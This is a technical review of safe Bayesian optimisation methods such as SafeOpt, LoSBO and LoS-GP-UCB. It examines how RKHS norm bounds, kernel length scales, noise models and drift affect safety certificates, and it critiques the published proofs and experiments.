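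The reply is fair, but the two restrictions fail in different ways. The bound ‖f‖_k ≤ B is either true or false for a given machine, whereas the new assumption is about how a collection of machines varies, and the user has no such collection to compare with the random functions. Even the paper's example of a function that satisfies the assumption is awkward, because its first t kernel centres must be the inputs the algorithm has measured, although the machine's function existed before the algorithm chose them.

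The random functions also cover a narrower range of norms than they appear to. With 500 terms and coefficients between −1 and 1, the paper points out that the norm can reach 500, but this happens only if the coefficients all equal 1 or all equal −1 and all the centres coincide. The root-mean-square norm before any data is √(500/3), about 12.9, and a norm of 50 practically never occurs. For a machine with a norm of 50, the first B would be too small in nearly every search rather than in 10% of them.

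To test the estimate, the researchers generated 200 functions with norms spread evenly between 1 and 10, and added measurements one at a time at random inputs. The estimate was too low for two of the 200 functions, well within the permitted 10%. But every norm in the test was below the random functions' typical value of 12.9, so the early estimates would have been high enough even without any information from the data. The inputs also came from the whole domain, whereas a real search has to start near its seed. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the method behaves for a rough function and a small seed set.

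The proof that B is valid at every step also has a gap. The proof keeps the smallest estimate so far, although the printed pseudocode keeps the largest. With the stated starting value of infinity, the pseudocode would never produce a finite bound, so the researchers presumably intended the minimum. But if any estimate is too small, the minimum keeps B too small at every later step. If 30 estimates each failed independently with probability 10%, at least one would fail with probability 96%. Successive estimates are strongly related, so the true probability is lower, but the proof's claim that it stays at 10% does not follow. Dividing α and κ among the steps would close the gap but widen the band.

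The printed formulas for the band also use two values of λ. If σ is the noise scale, the posterior uses λ = σ², while the width factor is correct for λ = σ. With σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the printed formula gives a noise term of 0.37 after one measurement, but it should be 4.3 for that posterior. An implementation should use the same λ in both places.

The algorithm uses locality more than PACSBO does. It places several cubes of increasing size around each measured input and estimates a norm for each cube. The paper applies its theorem to each cube separately, without dividing α among them. With three cubes per measurement, there are 90 local bounds after 30 measurements, and an error in any of them could lead to an unsafe trial. The cubes do help in higher dimensions because the algorithm can put a separate fine grid in each one.

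In a one-parameter test with a function of norm 5, the algorithm stayed safe and found the maximum. SafeOpt was too cautious to find it with B = 25 and tried unsafe inputs with B = 1. The researchers then used both methods to adjust controllers in six simulated tasks with between one and eight parameters, including a lunar lander and a walking robot. Their algorithm improved every controller without a safety violation. SafeOpt often failed with a small B, and with a large B it mostly explored very little or stopped early. These comparisons show how SafeOpt performs when B is guessed poorly, and its disadvantage would be smaller with a good guess. On a real Furuta pendulum, the algorithm started from a single safe setting and improved the controller in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

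### Extrapolating from finer and finer grids

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the remainder ‖f − s_X‖_k² from how quickly ‖s_X‖_k² levels off as the grid becomes finer, without assuming anything about how nature generates functions. For example, if the squared norms on three grids, each twice as fine as the last, are 3.0, 3.5 and 3.75, the increases are 0.5 and 0.25. If the increases keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 0.25, so the squared norm of f is 4 and its norm is 2.

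Their theorem states when such a pattern must eventually appear. It requires a kernel of Sobolev type, which means that its RKHS contains the functions with a certain number τ of square-integrable derivatives. Matérn kernels have this property. It also requires f to be somewhat smoother than membership in the RKHS demands. In terms of the Mercer coefficients, the sum

c_1²/s_1^θ + c_2²/s_2^θ + …

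must be finite for some θ above 1, whereas membership requires this only for θ = 1. Let Δ be the largest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest measured input. For θ between 1 and 2, the remainder then satisfies

‖f − s_X‖_k ≤ C Δ^((θ − 1)τ)

for some constant C. This is called superconvergence, because the error shrinks faster than membership in the RKHS alone would guarantee. The theorem also works in the other direction, since a function whose remainders shrink at this rate must have essentially this smoothness.

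The user doesn't need to know θ or C, because the algorithms estimate them from the data. The first algorithm estimates the norm itself:

1. Measure f on a series of increasingly dense, roughly uniform grids.
2. Compute ‖s_X‖_k² for each grid.
3. Fit the curve c − c'Δ^b to these values, where c, c' and b are free parameters.
4. Return √c, which is the norm that the curve predicts when Δ reaches zero.

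The second algorithm is designed to return an upper bound. It uses nested grids, each containing all the inputs of the previous one. It computes the norm of the change from each interpolant to the next and fits a power of Δ to these norms to predict future changes. It then sums the squares of the predicted changes as a geometric series and adds the total to the squared norm of the latest interpolant. In the earlier example, this gives 3.0 + 0.5/(1 − ½) = 4.0 for the squared norm, the same as the first method.

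The researchers tested both algorithms on six functions of one variable, using up to 513 noise-free values. The table gives some of the results for Matérn kernels, along with the norms they calculated analytically.

| Function on [−1, 1] | Matérn smoothness | First algorithm | Second algorithm | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The absolute value of x | 1/2 | 1.52753 | 1.52757 | 1.52752 |
| (x² − 1)² | 5/2 | 7.30864 | 7.31385 | 7.30122 |
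| sin(2πx) | 1/2 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| sin(2πx) | 3/2 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| sin(2πx) | 5/2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |

The estimates have errors below 1%. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but its result for the sine wave with smoothness 1/2 is 0.0016% below the true norm. This happens because the algorithm fits a curve through the observed changes, and the true changes can be above that curve. A user could cover the difference with a small safety factor.

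The error can be more serious if f has detail finer than the finest grid. The inequality for the remainder contains a constant C that can be arbitrarily large, so a finite series of grids can show steady halving just before a narrow dip makes the norm jump. The researchers acknowledge that their theorem is exact in the limit but that the algorithms are partly heuristic on finite data, which they compare to using the central limit theorem with a finite sample.

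The smoothness condition is still easier to judge than a value for B. An engineer who believes that f is several times differentiable can choose a rough Matérn kernel and have good reason to expect superconvergence. The method does not cover the squared exponential kernel, which many SafeOpt papers use. No known theorem allows us to infer a function's exact smoothness from its convergence rate under this kernel.

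The main obstacle to using the method with SafeOpt is that it needs noise-free values on a dense grid over the whole domain, including the unsafe part. The researchers used up to 6,561 values in two dimensions, whereas the quadrotor search used 30 experiments. A small seed set would allow an estimate of the norm only for the function restricted to a small region around that set. The example with the flat stretch shows how far this norm can be below the norm on the whole domain. Even inside the region, measurement noise would distort the interpolants. Extending the method to noisy or restricted measurements is future work.

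The researchers' own application, approximating a model predictive controller, avoids both problems. Such a controller solves an optimisation problem at every time step, which can be too slow for a real machine, so engineers sometimes replace it with a fast approximation. Because the original controller is a computer program, engineers can run it for any state without noise or danger. For a simulated chemical reactor, the first algorithm estimated a norm of 45.96. The researchers then fitted an interpolant to 50 random states, and the resulting error bound held at all 10,000 grid points they checked. This is weak evidence for the norm estimate, because a band can contain a function even when B is below the function's norm.

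A simulator of the machine also gives noise-free, safe data. An engineer could estimate the norm of the simulated score function f̃ and use it as a starting point for B. The real function then satisfies

‖f‖_k ≤ ‖f̃‖_k + ‖f − f̃‖_k

The last term is unknown, and it can be large even if the simulator is accurate to within 1% everywhere, because a small, fast ripple in the error has a large norm. To bound it, the engineer would have to know that the simulator's errors are smooth as well as small.

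### Functions with a highest frequency

The difficulty with ripples disappears if f contains no waves above a known frequency. Such functions are called band-limited, and they are common in signal processing. Csáji and Horváth (2025), in *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions by Improved Norm Bounds*, use a kernel whose RKHS consists of exactly these functions. The kernel gives all frequencies below the limit the same weight and excludes everything above it. Its norm is therefore simply

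‖f‖_k² = ∫ f(x)² dx

This integral contains no derivatives, so a user can estimate it as an ordinary average. If the inputs x_1, …, x_n are independent draws from a known probability density p, then the average of f(x_i)²/p(x_i) approaches ‖f‖_k² as n grows. The method also assumes a constant C for which f(x)² ≤ C · p(x) everywhere. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded quantities, then gives with probability at least 1 − α

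‖f‖_k² ≤ the average of f(x_i)²/p(x_i) + C √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

For α = 0.1, the last term is 0.15 C with 50 measurements and 0.05 C with 500. If the readings are noisy, Csáji and Horváth first construct a region that contains the true values at the measured inputs with high probability, then use the largest average that this region allows. The probability that the region misses the true values is added to α.

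They also give two tighter versions of the bound. One subtracts a random amount from the margin without changing its failure probability, which reduces the margin for 50 measurements to about 0.12 C on average. The other uses the variance of the observed values. In 100 noise-free trials, the randomised bound was tighter with 50 measurements, and the variance-based bound was tighter with 500.

Unlike the other estimators, this one gives an upper bound for a fixed function from a finite number of measurements. Its guarantee does not rely on a random model of f or on a trend continuing beyond the finest grid. But the inputs must be drawn independently from a density that is positive everywhere, so some may be unsafe. SafeOpt also chooses its inputs based on earlier readings, which makes the inputs dependent. The data-based bound therefore cannot start from a small seed set.

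However, the assumptions give a bound without any data. Integrating f(x)² ≤ C · p(x) over all inputs gives ‖f‖_k² ≤ C, because a density integrates to 1. A user who can justify both C and the frequency limit can set B = √C before the first measurement and use as small a seed set as they like.

For example, suppose f has one parameter, stays between −1 and 1 over a range five times its shortest wavelength, and is negligible outside that range. With the kernel rescaled to a prior variance of 1, B is about 3.2. If the safety threshold h is 0, a noise-free reading of 1 is then enough to show that inputs within just under a tenth of the shortest wavelength of the measured point are safe.

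Engineers can sometimes justify a frequency limit for a signal that varies over time because a filter has removed everything above it. No such filter applies to a controller's score as a function of its gains. If the machine suddenly becomes unstable at some setting, the score can have a kink or a steep drop there, and such features contain arbitrarily high frequencies. The band-limited kernel rules out these features, so its confidence band could exclude the part of the function that makes the search dangerous.

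## When the kernel, its length scale or the noise model is wrong

A bound B on the RKHS norm of f is specific to one kernel. If the regression uses a different kernel, a B that was correct for the first can be far too small, and if f lies outside the new kernel's RKHS, no finite B is large enough. β can still be computed in these cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees the resulting confidence bounds. The noise term similarly relies on the noise having zero mean and being sub-Gaussian with the assumed scale R.

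Fiedler and colleagues consider the length scale arguably the most important kernel setting in practice. Overestimating it has very different consequences from underestimating it.

### Function spaces for different length scales

For the squared exponential kernel with d parameters, the kernel's Fourier transform at frequency ω is

S(ω) ∝ ℓ^d exp(−ℓ²ω²/2)

and the squared norm of f is an integral of |F(ω)|²/S(ω). Replacing ℓ with a shorter length scale ℓ' lowers S at low frequencies, by a factor of at most (ℓ/ℓ')^d, and raises it at high ones. The norm can therefore grow only by a limited amount:

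‖f‖_ℓ' ≤ (ℓ/ℓ')^(d/2) ‖f‖_ℓ for ℓ' < ℓ

Every function in the RKHS for one length scale also belongs to the RKHS for every shorter one. But a function that varies quickly can have a finite norm under a short length scale and an infinite norm under a long one.

A single bump k(·, x_0) with the true length scale has norm 1. If the user assumes a length scale r times as long, the bump's squared norm in one dimension becomes 1/(r√(2 − r²)). The norm rises to 1.89 when the assumed length scale is one fifth of the true one, and also when it is only 40% too long. From about 41% too long (r = √2), the norm is infinite. On a finite grid it stays finite but can be very large.

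A wrong length scale does less harm with a Matérn kernel, because it changes a function's norm but not whether the function belongs to the kernel's space. With smoothness 3/2 and one input parameter, the norm can grow by a factor of up to 8 if the length scale is four times too long, and up to √5 (about 2.2) if it is five times too short.

A user who shortens the length scale from ℓ to ℓ' also has to raise the norm bound B by the factor (ℓ/ℓ')^(d/2). Otherwise, the theorem may not apply, even though the function belongs to the new kernel's RKHS.

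### A narrow band between two measurements

Suppose the true length scale is 1, and an engineer has measured f at −1 and at 1, reading 1 both times. At 0, f is −0.1, which is unsafe if h = 0. Under the correct kernel, a function with these three values can have a norm of 2.4, so B = 3 is a valid bound for it. The table shows results from the determinant formula with B = 3, λ = 0.01, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Its last column gives the smallest norm a function with the three true values can have under each kernel.

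| Assumed length scale | Mean at 0 | Standard deviation at 0 | β | Lower bound at 0 | Smallest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 7.3 | −7.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 7.3 | −3.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.085 | 7.1 | 0.42 | 25.6 |

With the assumed length scale of 4, the standard deviation is seven times smaller than it should be, while β hardly changes. Direct certification then classifies the unsafe input as safe by a comfortable margin. The engineer computed β correctly, but B = 3 was a bound under a different kernel, and with the assumed kernel B would have to be at least 25.6.

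A reading of −0.1 at that input would be more than eight standard deviations from the model's prediction, even allowing for noise. But the model's standard deviations at other inputs would be the same as after an unsurprising reading.

### What the misspecification tests found

Fiedler and colleagues tested three such errors with Real-β-SafeOpt, the version that computes β from the determinant. The test functions had norm 10 under a Matérn kernel, and the algorithm used B = 10 and δ = 0.01.

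In the first test, the model's length scale was four times too long. The published paper reports safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, but it also reports that the worst function had violations in 943 of its 10,000 runs, or 9.43%. The worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The earlier preprint by Fiedler and colleagues contains the same contradiction. Either figure implies that at least one function had a violation rate above 9%, when the permitted rate was 1%.

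The norm calculation suggests why. If the kernel had smoothness 3/2, as in their other Matérn tests, a single bump's norm would rise from 1 to 3.0. The norms of functions made of many bumps with random signs would typically grow by a similar factor, so B = 10 would have been about a third of the required bound. All the functions remained in the RKHS, but their larger norms caused the damage.

In the second test, the length scale was five times too short. Both algorithms found worse inputs than in the first test, as expected when each measurement is informative over a shorter distance. The paper gives no violation count for this test.

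The third test used the wrong kernel family. The functions came from a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, while the regression used a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale. Performance was almost the same as with the correct kernel, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the correct length scale mattered more than the correct family. Sums of these Matérn bumps are not infinitely differentiable, so no finite B is valid under the squared exponential kernel. They again report no violation count, and the search's safety cannot be judged from its performance alone.

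*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* tunes the tilt and beam width of simulated mobile-network antennas. Its main experiments use β = 2 and a length scale of 1, which the paper describes as a good balance and a standard choice. An appendix repeats the comparison with a length scale of 4. According to the paper, the longer length scale narrows the intervals near the observations and makes the algorithm more likely to try distant settings, which raises the risk of trying unsafe ones.

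A length scale has the same units as the input, so a value of 1 cannot be standard across problems unless their inputs are scaled the same way. Without that scaling, it could mean one degree of antenna tilt in one problem and one unit of controller gain in another.

### Fitting the kernel during the search

Instead of choosing the length scale in advance, ordinary Bayesian optimisation often fits it to the readings, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density the model assigns to the data. In a safe search, the early readings come from a small region where the function may vary little, so the fit can favour a length scale that is much too long.

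Suppose the first two readings are both 1, at inputs one true length scale apart, with a prior variance of 1 and λ = 0.01. The marginal likelihood rises with the length scale and is 6.4 times as high for an infinite length scale as for the true one. With an infinite length scale, f is constant under the model, with a standard deviation of 0.07 at every input. A band with β = 2 then has a lower bound of 0.85 everywhere, and direct certification classifies the whole domain as safe after two readings.

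An upper limit on the length scale would prevent this. But the fit would return that limit, so the safety of the next step would depend on a number the user chose before seeing any data.

Fitting the kernel to the data also breaks the proof in two places. To bound the noise, the proof averages over random functions drawn from a GP whose kernel was fixed in advance. If the algorithm picks the kernel after seeing the readings, the choice depends on past noise, and the averaged quantity may no longer be a supermartingale. To bound the bias, the proof needs a norm bound B that is valid for whichever kernel the algorithm chooses.

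The user can solve the first of these problems, with a modest increase in the noise bound, by listing the possible kernels beforehand. With 100 candidates, using δ/100 in the noise bound for each kernel makes all 100 bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the algorithm may switch freely between kernels. With δ = 0.01, λ = 0.01 and R = 0.1, this raises the noise term after one measurement from 3.7 to 4.8.

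Finding a valid B for every candidate is much harder. The norm may be infinite for candidates with long length scales, which are the ones the data favour when the early readings are flat. Fiedler and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for hyperparameters adapted during optimisation are only slowly emerging, and they exclude such adaptation from their analysis of Real-β-SafeOpt.

### Allowing for an error in the kernel

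The nesting of the spaces suggests a way to protect safety when the user knows only a range for the length scale. If f has norm at most B for some length scale between ℓ_min and ℓ_max, the algorithm can use ℓ_min in the regression and replace B with

B · (ℓ_max/ℓ_min)^(d/2)

The inequality above makes this bound valid whichever length scale in the range is right, so the algorithm doesn't need to fit one. The same factor works for Matérn kernels. For a range from 0.5 to 2 and an original B of 3, the new bound is 6 with one parameter, 12 with two and 192 with six. The shorter length scale also reduces how far the algorithm can generalise from each measurement. With several parameters, a search that uses these settings may never expand beyond its seed.

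The other kind of error is a function that is close to the assumed RKHS but not in it. Suppose f = g + r, where g has norm at most B and the remainder r never exceeds a known number e in size. The remainder adds an error of up to e to each of the t readings. Combining this with the limit on the regression weights from the derivation of β_t gives the band

μ_t(x) ± [ (β + e√(t/λ)) σ_t(x) + e ]

where β is the width factor for g after t measurements. For λ = 0.01 and 30 measurements, a remainder of 0.01 adds 0.55 to the width factor and a remainder of 0.1 adds 5.5. However often the algorithm repeats a measurement, the half-width stays above about 2e, because averaging cannot remove an error that is always the same.

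This band is safe to use if e is correct, so a smooth kernel can still work when the function has a small kink. But the user needs both B and e, and reducing one usually increases the other, because a function g that follows the kink more closely has a larger norm. If f drops suddenly at the edge of stability, no smooth g with a moderate norm stays close to f, so e has to be about half the size of the drop.

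Two approaches come from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) study unknown hyperparameters in *No-regret Bayesian optimization with unknown hyperparameters*, and Bogunovic and Krause (2021) study functions that do not match the model in *Misspecified Gaussian process bandit optimization*. Fiedler and colleagues reject both as repairs for SafeOpt because either method might sample unsafe inputs.

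A guarantee on regret, the total shortfall against the best input, is easier to restore than a safety guarantee. An algorithm can start with a length scale that is too long and gradually shorten it. Once the length scale is short enough and the norm bound large enough, the confidence band becomes valid, and the earlier bad choices add only a limited amount to the regret. In a safe search, one of those choices may already have crashed the robot. A safe algorithm could only start with a short length scale and lengthen it, but data from inside the region it has measured can't show that the longer length scale is valid outside that region.

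Fiedler and colleagues also mention theoretical work by Wynne and colleagues (2021) on regression with the wrong kernel, but conclude that the form of its guarantees doesn't help SafeOpt either.

### Borrowing data from a similar machine

Data from similar machines could reduce the guesswork about the kernel and enlarge the initial safe set. In the mobile-network study, the algorithm finds the antenna most similar to the new one and adds ten data points from it to the new antenna's model before running SafeOpt-MC as usual. When the other antenna was a good match, the search reached the best tilt about seven iterations sooner, which the researchers equate with seven days in a live network.

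The borrowed values differ from the new antenna's function because the two antennas differ. This difference doesn't average to zero, so the values are not noisy readings of that function. The algorithm partly accounts for this by giving every data point an extra coordinate, which is 1 for the new antenna's own data and the Pearson correlation between the two antennas for the borrowed data.

How much this discounts the borrowed data depends on the kernel's length scale for the extra coordinate. If that length scale is 1, the value the paper lists for its main experiments, an antenna with a correlation of 0.15 still has a GP correlation of exp(−0.85²/2) = 0.70 with the new one, so the model would give considerable weight to data from a nearly unrelated antenna.

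The similarity score is also a weak basis for a safety certificate. To choose a tilt for the new antenna, the algorithm compares how the antennas' performance responds to beam width, although safety depends on how their coverage responds to tilt. Even a perfect correlation between two coverage functions would not be enough, because Pearson correlation ignores a constant offset. Two antennas can respond identically to tilt while the second always serves fewer users, so a tilt that is safe for the first may be unsafe for the second.

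In the run the paper illustrates, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions, and the algorithm explored all of them. At least at first, only data from another antenna could certify the regions away from the starting point. With poorly matched antennas, the method found good settings about as fast as SafeOpt-MC did without borrowed data. The comparison measures the best value found at each iteration, so it doesn't show how often trials were unsafe.

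The band for a function with a remainder would give a valid certificate if the user could bound the difference between the antennas. The paper sets the noise variance for the safety function to 0.00001, and the function ranges from 0 to 1. At that variance, with ten borrowed points, allowing for a difference of up to 0.1 would add 100 to β. Treating borrowed data as almost noise-free therefore allows for hardly any difference between the antennas.

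### Noise that depends on the input or has heavy tails

In controller tuning, most of the noise may come from the experiment itself. Stenger and colleagues describe each measurement as the controller's expected cost plus a deviation caused by, for example, random disturbances or a different initial state. Such disturbances affect some controllers' results more than others', so the noise depends on the input.

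The noise in the measured cost can depend on the controller. For example, suppose a system's state is multiplied by a, which the controller determines, at every time step and then receives a random disturbance with variance 1. The cost is the average squared state over 1,000 steps. Its standard deviation between experiments is about 0.08 with a = 0.5 and about 2.0 with a = 0.95, which is near the edge of stability but still stable. Estimating R by repeating the seed experiment at a = 0.5 would therefore make it about 26 times too small at a = 0.95. If the disturbances are normal, the cost is also not sub-Gaussian for any R, because it is an average of squares and its tails are too heavy.

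The usual confidence band can remain valid when the noise level varies with the input. The proof requires only that the noise in each reading be sub-Gaussian with scale at most R, so the user can set R to the largest scale anywhere in the domain. The band is then wider than necessary where the noise is small.

Rare sensor faults are harder to handle. Suppose one reading in a thousand is off by 2 in either direction, while ordinary noise never exceeds 0.1. A search with 30 measurements has a 3% chance of at least one fault. With B = 10 and R = 0.1, the band after one measurement had a half-width of 1.37, so a fault of +2 at an input with true value 0.1 would give a lower bound of 0.7, which is above the true value. Because these faults are bounded, a larger R can cover them, but it has to be a little over 0.5, which makes the noise term five times as large to account for a few readings. If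 the noise is heavy-tailed, no finite R is large enough.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, which appeared in December 2025, replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption. It requires that the user can draw random samples from the noise distribution, which may have heavy tails and depend on the input. For each measurement, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw m_t simulated noise values.
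2. Use the largest absolute value among them as a bound n_t on the noise in the real reading.
3. Compute the width factor from all the bounds so far.

After t measurements, the width factor is

β = B + √(ρ_t/λ) · √(n_1² + … + n_t²)

where ρ_t is the largest eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ and is always below 1. This comes from the same error bound as the determinant formula, but it bounds the size of the noise vector directly instead of using a supermartingale.

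The number of draws depends on two probabilities, p and κ. With confidence 1 − κ over the simulated values, each real noise value exceeds its bound with probability at most p. The experiments use p = 0.1 and κ = 0.001. For a single function, these settings require 71 draws for the first measurement and 135 for the thirtieth.

According to the theorem, the whole search is safe with probability 1 − p, but p applies to each reading separately. If every bound had a 10% chance of failing, all 30 would hold in only 4% of searches. Each bound's actual chance of failing is only about 1%, because that is how often a new value exceeds the largest of 100 draws, but at least one of the 30 bounds would still fail in about 23% of searches.

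Most such failures would do no harm. The formula sums the squares of the bounds, and for normal noise this total is usually about seven times the sum of the squares of the real noise. One bad bound among many therefore rarely makes β too small, although the margin is smaller early in the search. Dividing p among the measurements would repair the proof. The thirtieth measurement would then need about 210,000 draws, which is easy for a computer if the noise distribution is simple.

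The method's generality makes repeated measurements less useful. Under the usual bound, repeating a measurement can make the band arbitrarily narrow. Here β grows roughly like √t, which cancels the decrease in σ_t, so the half-width at an input measured t times stays near the typical size of a single noise bound, or about 2.7 standard deviations for normal noise. Intersecting the interval with earlier ones may narrow it further, but the paper leaves open whether the search always finishes in finite time.

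In the heavy-tailed test, the noise followed a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, multiplied by a fifth of the input's absolute value. The new algorithm stayed safe in the run the paper shows, while SafeOpt with the usual bound tried unsafe inputs. However, the researchers set R = 0.00001 in the usual bound. At an input of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.11, about 11,000 times as large. The test shows what happens when R is far too small, but it does not compare the new method with SafeOpt using a reasonable, though formally invalid, value such as R = 0.2.

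The second application was a simulated robot arm with two controller parameters, where 200 iterations produced no safety violations. The noise was assumed to be normal with the same variance everywhere, so this experiment didn't test other kinds of noise. All the experiments also used 1 as the function's norm. This was correct by construction in the artificial tests, but the robot's reward and safety functions weren't constructed to have that norm.

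A user who knows only R cannot draw noise samples, because many distributions share the same R. The paper recommends a normal distribution with standard deviation R as a conservative substitute, but it isn't always conservative for this purpose. For example, noise that equals ±2.75R in 4.4% of readings and zero otherwise is sub-Gaussian with scale R, while normal noise exceeds that size only 0.6% of the time.

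### Functions that change during the search

All the bounds so far assume that f does not change over time. But a quadrotor's battery drains and its propellers wear, and a patient may respond differently to the same stimulation after ten weeks. Stenger and colleagues treat time-varying optimisation and safe optimisation as separate extensions of the basic method, but a long safe search can need both.

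If the user knows a limit v on how much f can change between one measurement and the next, an old reading is like a reading with a constant error of at most v times its age. With n readings aged 1 to n, the width factor then needs the extra term

(v/√λ) · √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

For v = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, this term is 9.7 with 30 readings. Keeping only the ten most recent readings reduces it to 2.0 but discards the information in the older ones, so the algorithm may have to withdraw certificates. The proof must also divide δ among the different sets of readings the algorithm might use.

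An event-triggered rule would keep all the data until a new measurement contradicts the model, then restart. This wastes fewer measurements when changes are rare, but it can detect a change too late. If the true value at a certified input has fallen below h, the measurement that reveals this is itself an unsafe trial. Restarting also requires a seed set that is still safe, and the change may have made those inputs unsafe too.

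The original SafeOpt handles drift especially badly because its lower bounds never fall. A bound that was correct for a fresh battery still applies when the battery is nearly empty. The practical version of SafeOpt-MC lets the bounds fall, but it still treats old readings as equally reliable as new ones. If the cause of the drift can be measured, as with battery voltage, adding it to the model as a context avoids this problem, provided the kernel's length scale for voltage is not too long.

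## Certifying safety without the Gaussian-process band

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues introduced LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), whose safety test does not depend on the norm bound or the kernel. LoSBO certifies inputs directly from the measurements and uses a GP only to choose among inputs it has already certified. Other researchers keep a statistical model in the certificate but change what that model must estimate correctly, or they accept a limited number of unsafe trials.

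### A certificate from a single reading

LoSBO needs two numbers from the user: the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at an input x', it certifies every input x for which

y − E − L · d(x', x) ≥ h

It adds these inputs to the safe set and never removes them. The expanders, the potential maximisers and the rule of measuring at the input with the widest interval are the same as in SafeOpt.

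The safety proof again takes one line:

h ≤ y − E − L · d(x', x) ≤ f(x') − L · d(x', x) ≤ f(x)

The second inequality holds because noise can raise a reading by at most E, and the third is the Lipschitz condition. This argument has no failure probability δ, so if L and E are correct and the seeds are safe, no run tries an unsafe input.

Suppose y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 10 and h = 0. LoSBO then certifies every input within (1 − 0.1)/10 = 0.09 of the measured one. In the earlier comparison of bands, B = 10 implied the same L, with distance measured in length scales, and the determinant bound certified no new inputs after the same reading. Knowing f(x') exactly would have extended the certified distance only to about 0.10, so LoSBO certifies most of the distance possible from one noisy reading.

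No other rule could certify more from L and E alone. At each input x, the lowest function compatible with all the readings equals the largest of the values y_i − E − L · d(x_i, x). Where that value is below h, f could be unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this argument is standard in systems identification, the part of control engineering that builds models from data, where Milanese and Novara popularised it in 2004.

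The kernel and β now affect only which certified input the algorithm measures next. A user can change β in the middle of a run or refit the length scale after every reading, and a bad choice wastes measurements but doesn't endanger the machine. The user can therefore set β by trial and error, but L and E must be right before the first measurement.

The proof also works under weaker assumptions. The noise limit may depend on the input or the time, and the user can replace L · d with another increasing function of the distance. For example, c√d allows f to change more sharply over very short distances than any linear bound does.

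### Why the noise limit may be doubled

If the noise never exceeds 0.1, then E = 0.1 is enough for safety. But LoSBO may then certify inputs whose true value is barely above h, and about half of the readings there would fall below h. The operator would see an apparent violation and might trigger an emergency stop, even though nothing unsafe had happened.

Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest setting E to twice the noise bound. A newly certified input then has a true value at least one noise bound above h, so no reading there can fall below h. In the example, this reduces the certified distance from 0.09 to 0.08. They leave the choice of E to the user because avoiding false alarms shortens the certified distance.

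### Results in the 2024 simulations

Fiedler and colleagues also tested LoSBO in their SafeOpt simulations, with β = 2 and E set to twice the noise bound. LoSBO never tried an unsafe input. It failed to start in 0.018% of runs, compared with 30.40% for SafeOpt with the correct norm, and its final performance was 90.90%, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* attributes LoSBO's better performance to optimism, since the narrow band makes it explore more boldly without risking safety. LoSBO also outperformed SafeOpt on functions from a Matérn kernel, and its performance fell less when the assumed length scale was four times too long.

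LoSBO was certain to avoid violations in those runs because the researchers gave it a valid noise limit E and a valid Lipschitz constant L, so the runs test how well it optimises. The published tests vary the kernel and its length scale but not L or E, so they do not show how often LoSBO fails when a user sets either one slightly wrong.

The conditions also suited a method that relies on single readings. The noise never exceeded 0.01, which is small for functions of norm 10. The researchers also chose starting points whose true values were at least E above the threshold h, so a run could fail to start only if its starting value was very close to that minimum. SafeOpt had the same starting points, but LoSBO benefits more from this choice because it cannot start from a seed only just above h.

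### No guarantee of full exploration

SafeOpt's convergence proof relies on narrow confidence intervals to certify new inputs as safe. LoSBO certifies inputs from individual readings, regardless of how narrow the intervals are, and Fiedler and colleagues found no easy way to adapt the proof to it. They suspect that LoSBO can fail to explore properly in some pathological cases, although they saw no such cases in their experiments.

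The eleven-point grid from the description of SafeOpt, with L = 5 and h = 0, provides such a case. An input needs a lower bound of at least 0.5 to certify its neighbour. Suppose its true value is 0.55 and the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. With E = 0.1, LoSBO needs a reading of at least 0.6, which happens a quarter of the time, so a few repetitions are enough. With the doubled limit, E = 0.2, it needs a reading of at least 0.7, but no reading can exceed 0.65, so the neighbour stays uncertified however often the algorithm measures. Under a valid band, the input's upper bound never falls below 0.55, so the input remains an expander and the algorithm keeps measuring it.

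Fiedler and colleagues argue that the missing guarantee matters little, because users can adjust β if exploration is poor. Adjusting β helps if the band is so narrow that the algorithm has discarded a useful input, but not in this example, where β has no effect on what a reading can certify. Doubling E can therefore prevent the algorithm from ever reaching some safe inputs, as well as slowing the search.

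### LoS-GP-UCB: removing the grid

The inputs that one reading certifies form a ball around the measured input, with radius (y − E − h)/L. After 30 measurements, the safe set consists of at most 30 such balls and the seeds. LoS-GP-UCB, which Fiedler and colleagues introduced together with LoSBO, uses this simple shape to search a continuous space:

x_{t+1} = the input in any of the balls that maximises μ_t(x) + β_t σ_t(x)

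The algorithm starts a gradient-based search from several points in each ball and keeps the best result. It needs no grid or expander test, and the searches can run in parallel using standard software. If the search misses the highest point, the algorithm measures a less useful input that is still inside a certified ball.

LoS-GP-UCB uses the same selection rule as SAFE-UCB, which sometimes got stuck in the original SafeOpt experiments. To see whether LoS-GP-UCB has the same problem, Fiedler and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 one-dimensional functions. It performed slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with a correctly computed β. They suspect that the optimistic choice of β = 2 prevented serious under-exploration.

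They also ran it for 100 iterations each on standard test functions with two and six parameters and on a ten-dimensional bell-shaped function. They describe the performance as excellent, but they compared it only with random search. The bell-shaped function is also easy to optimize, since it has a single peak that a search can climb from any starting point.

### Tuning a car with two safety constraints

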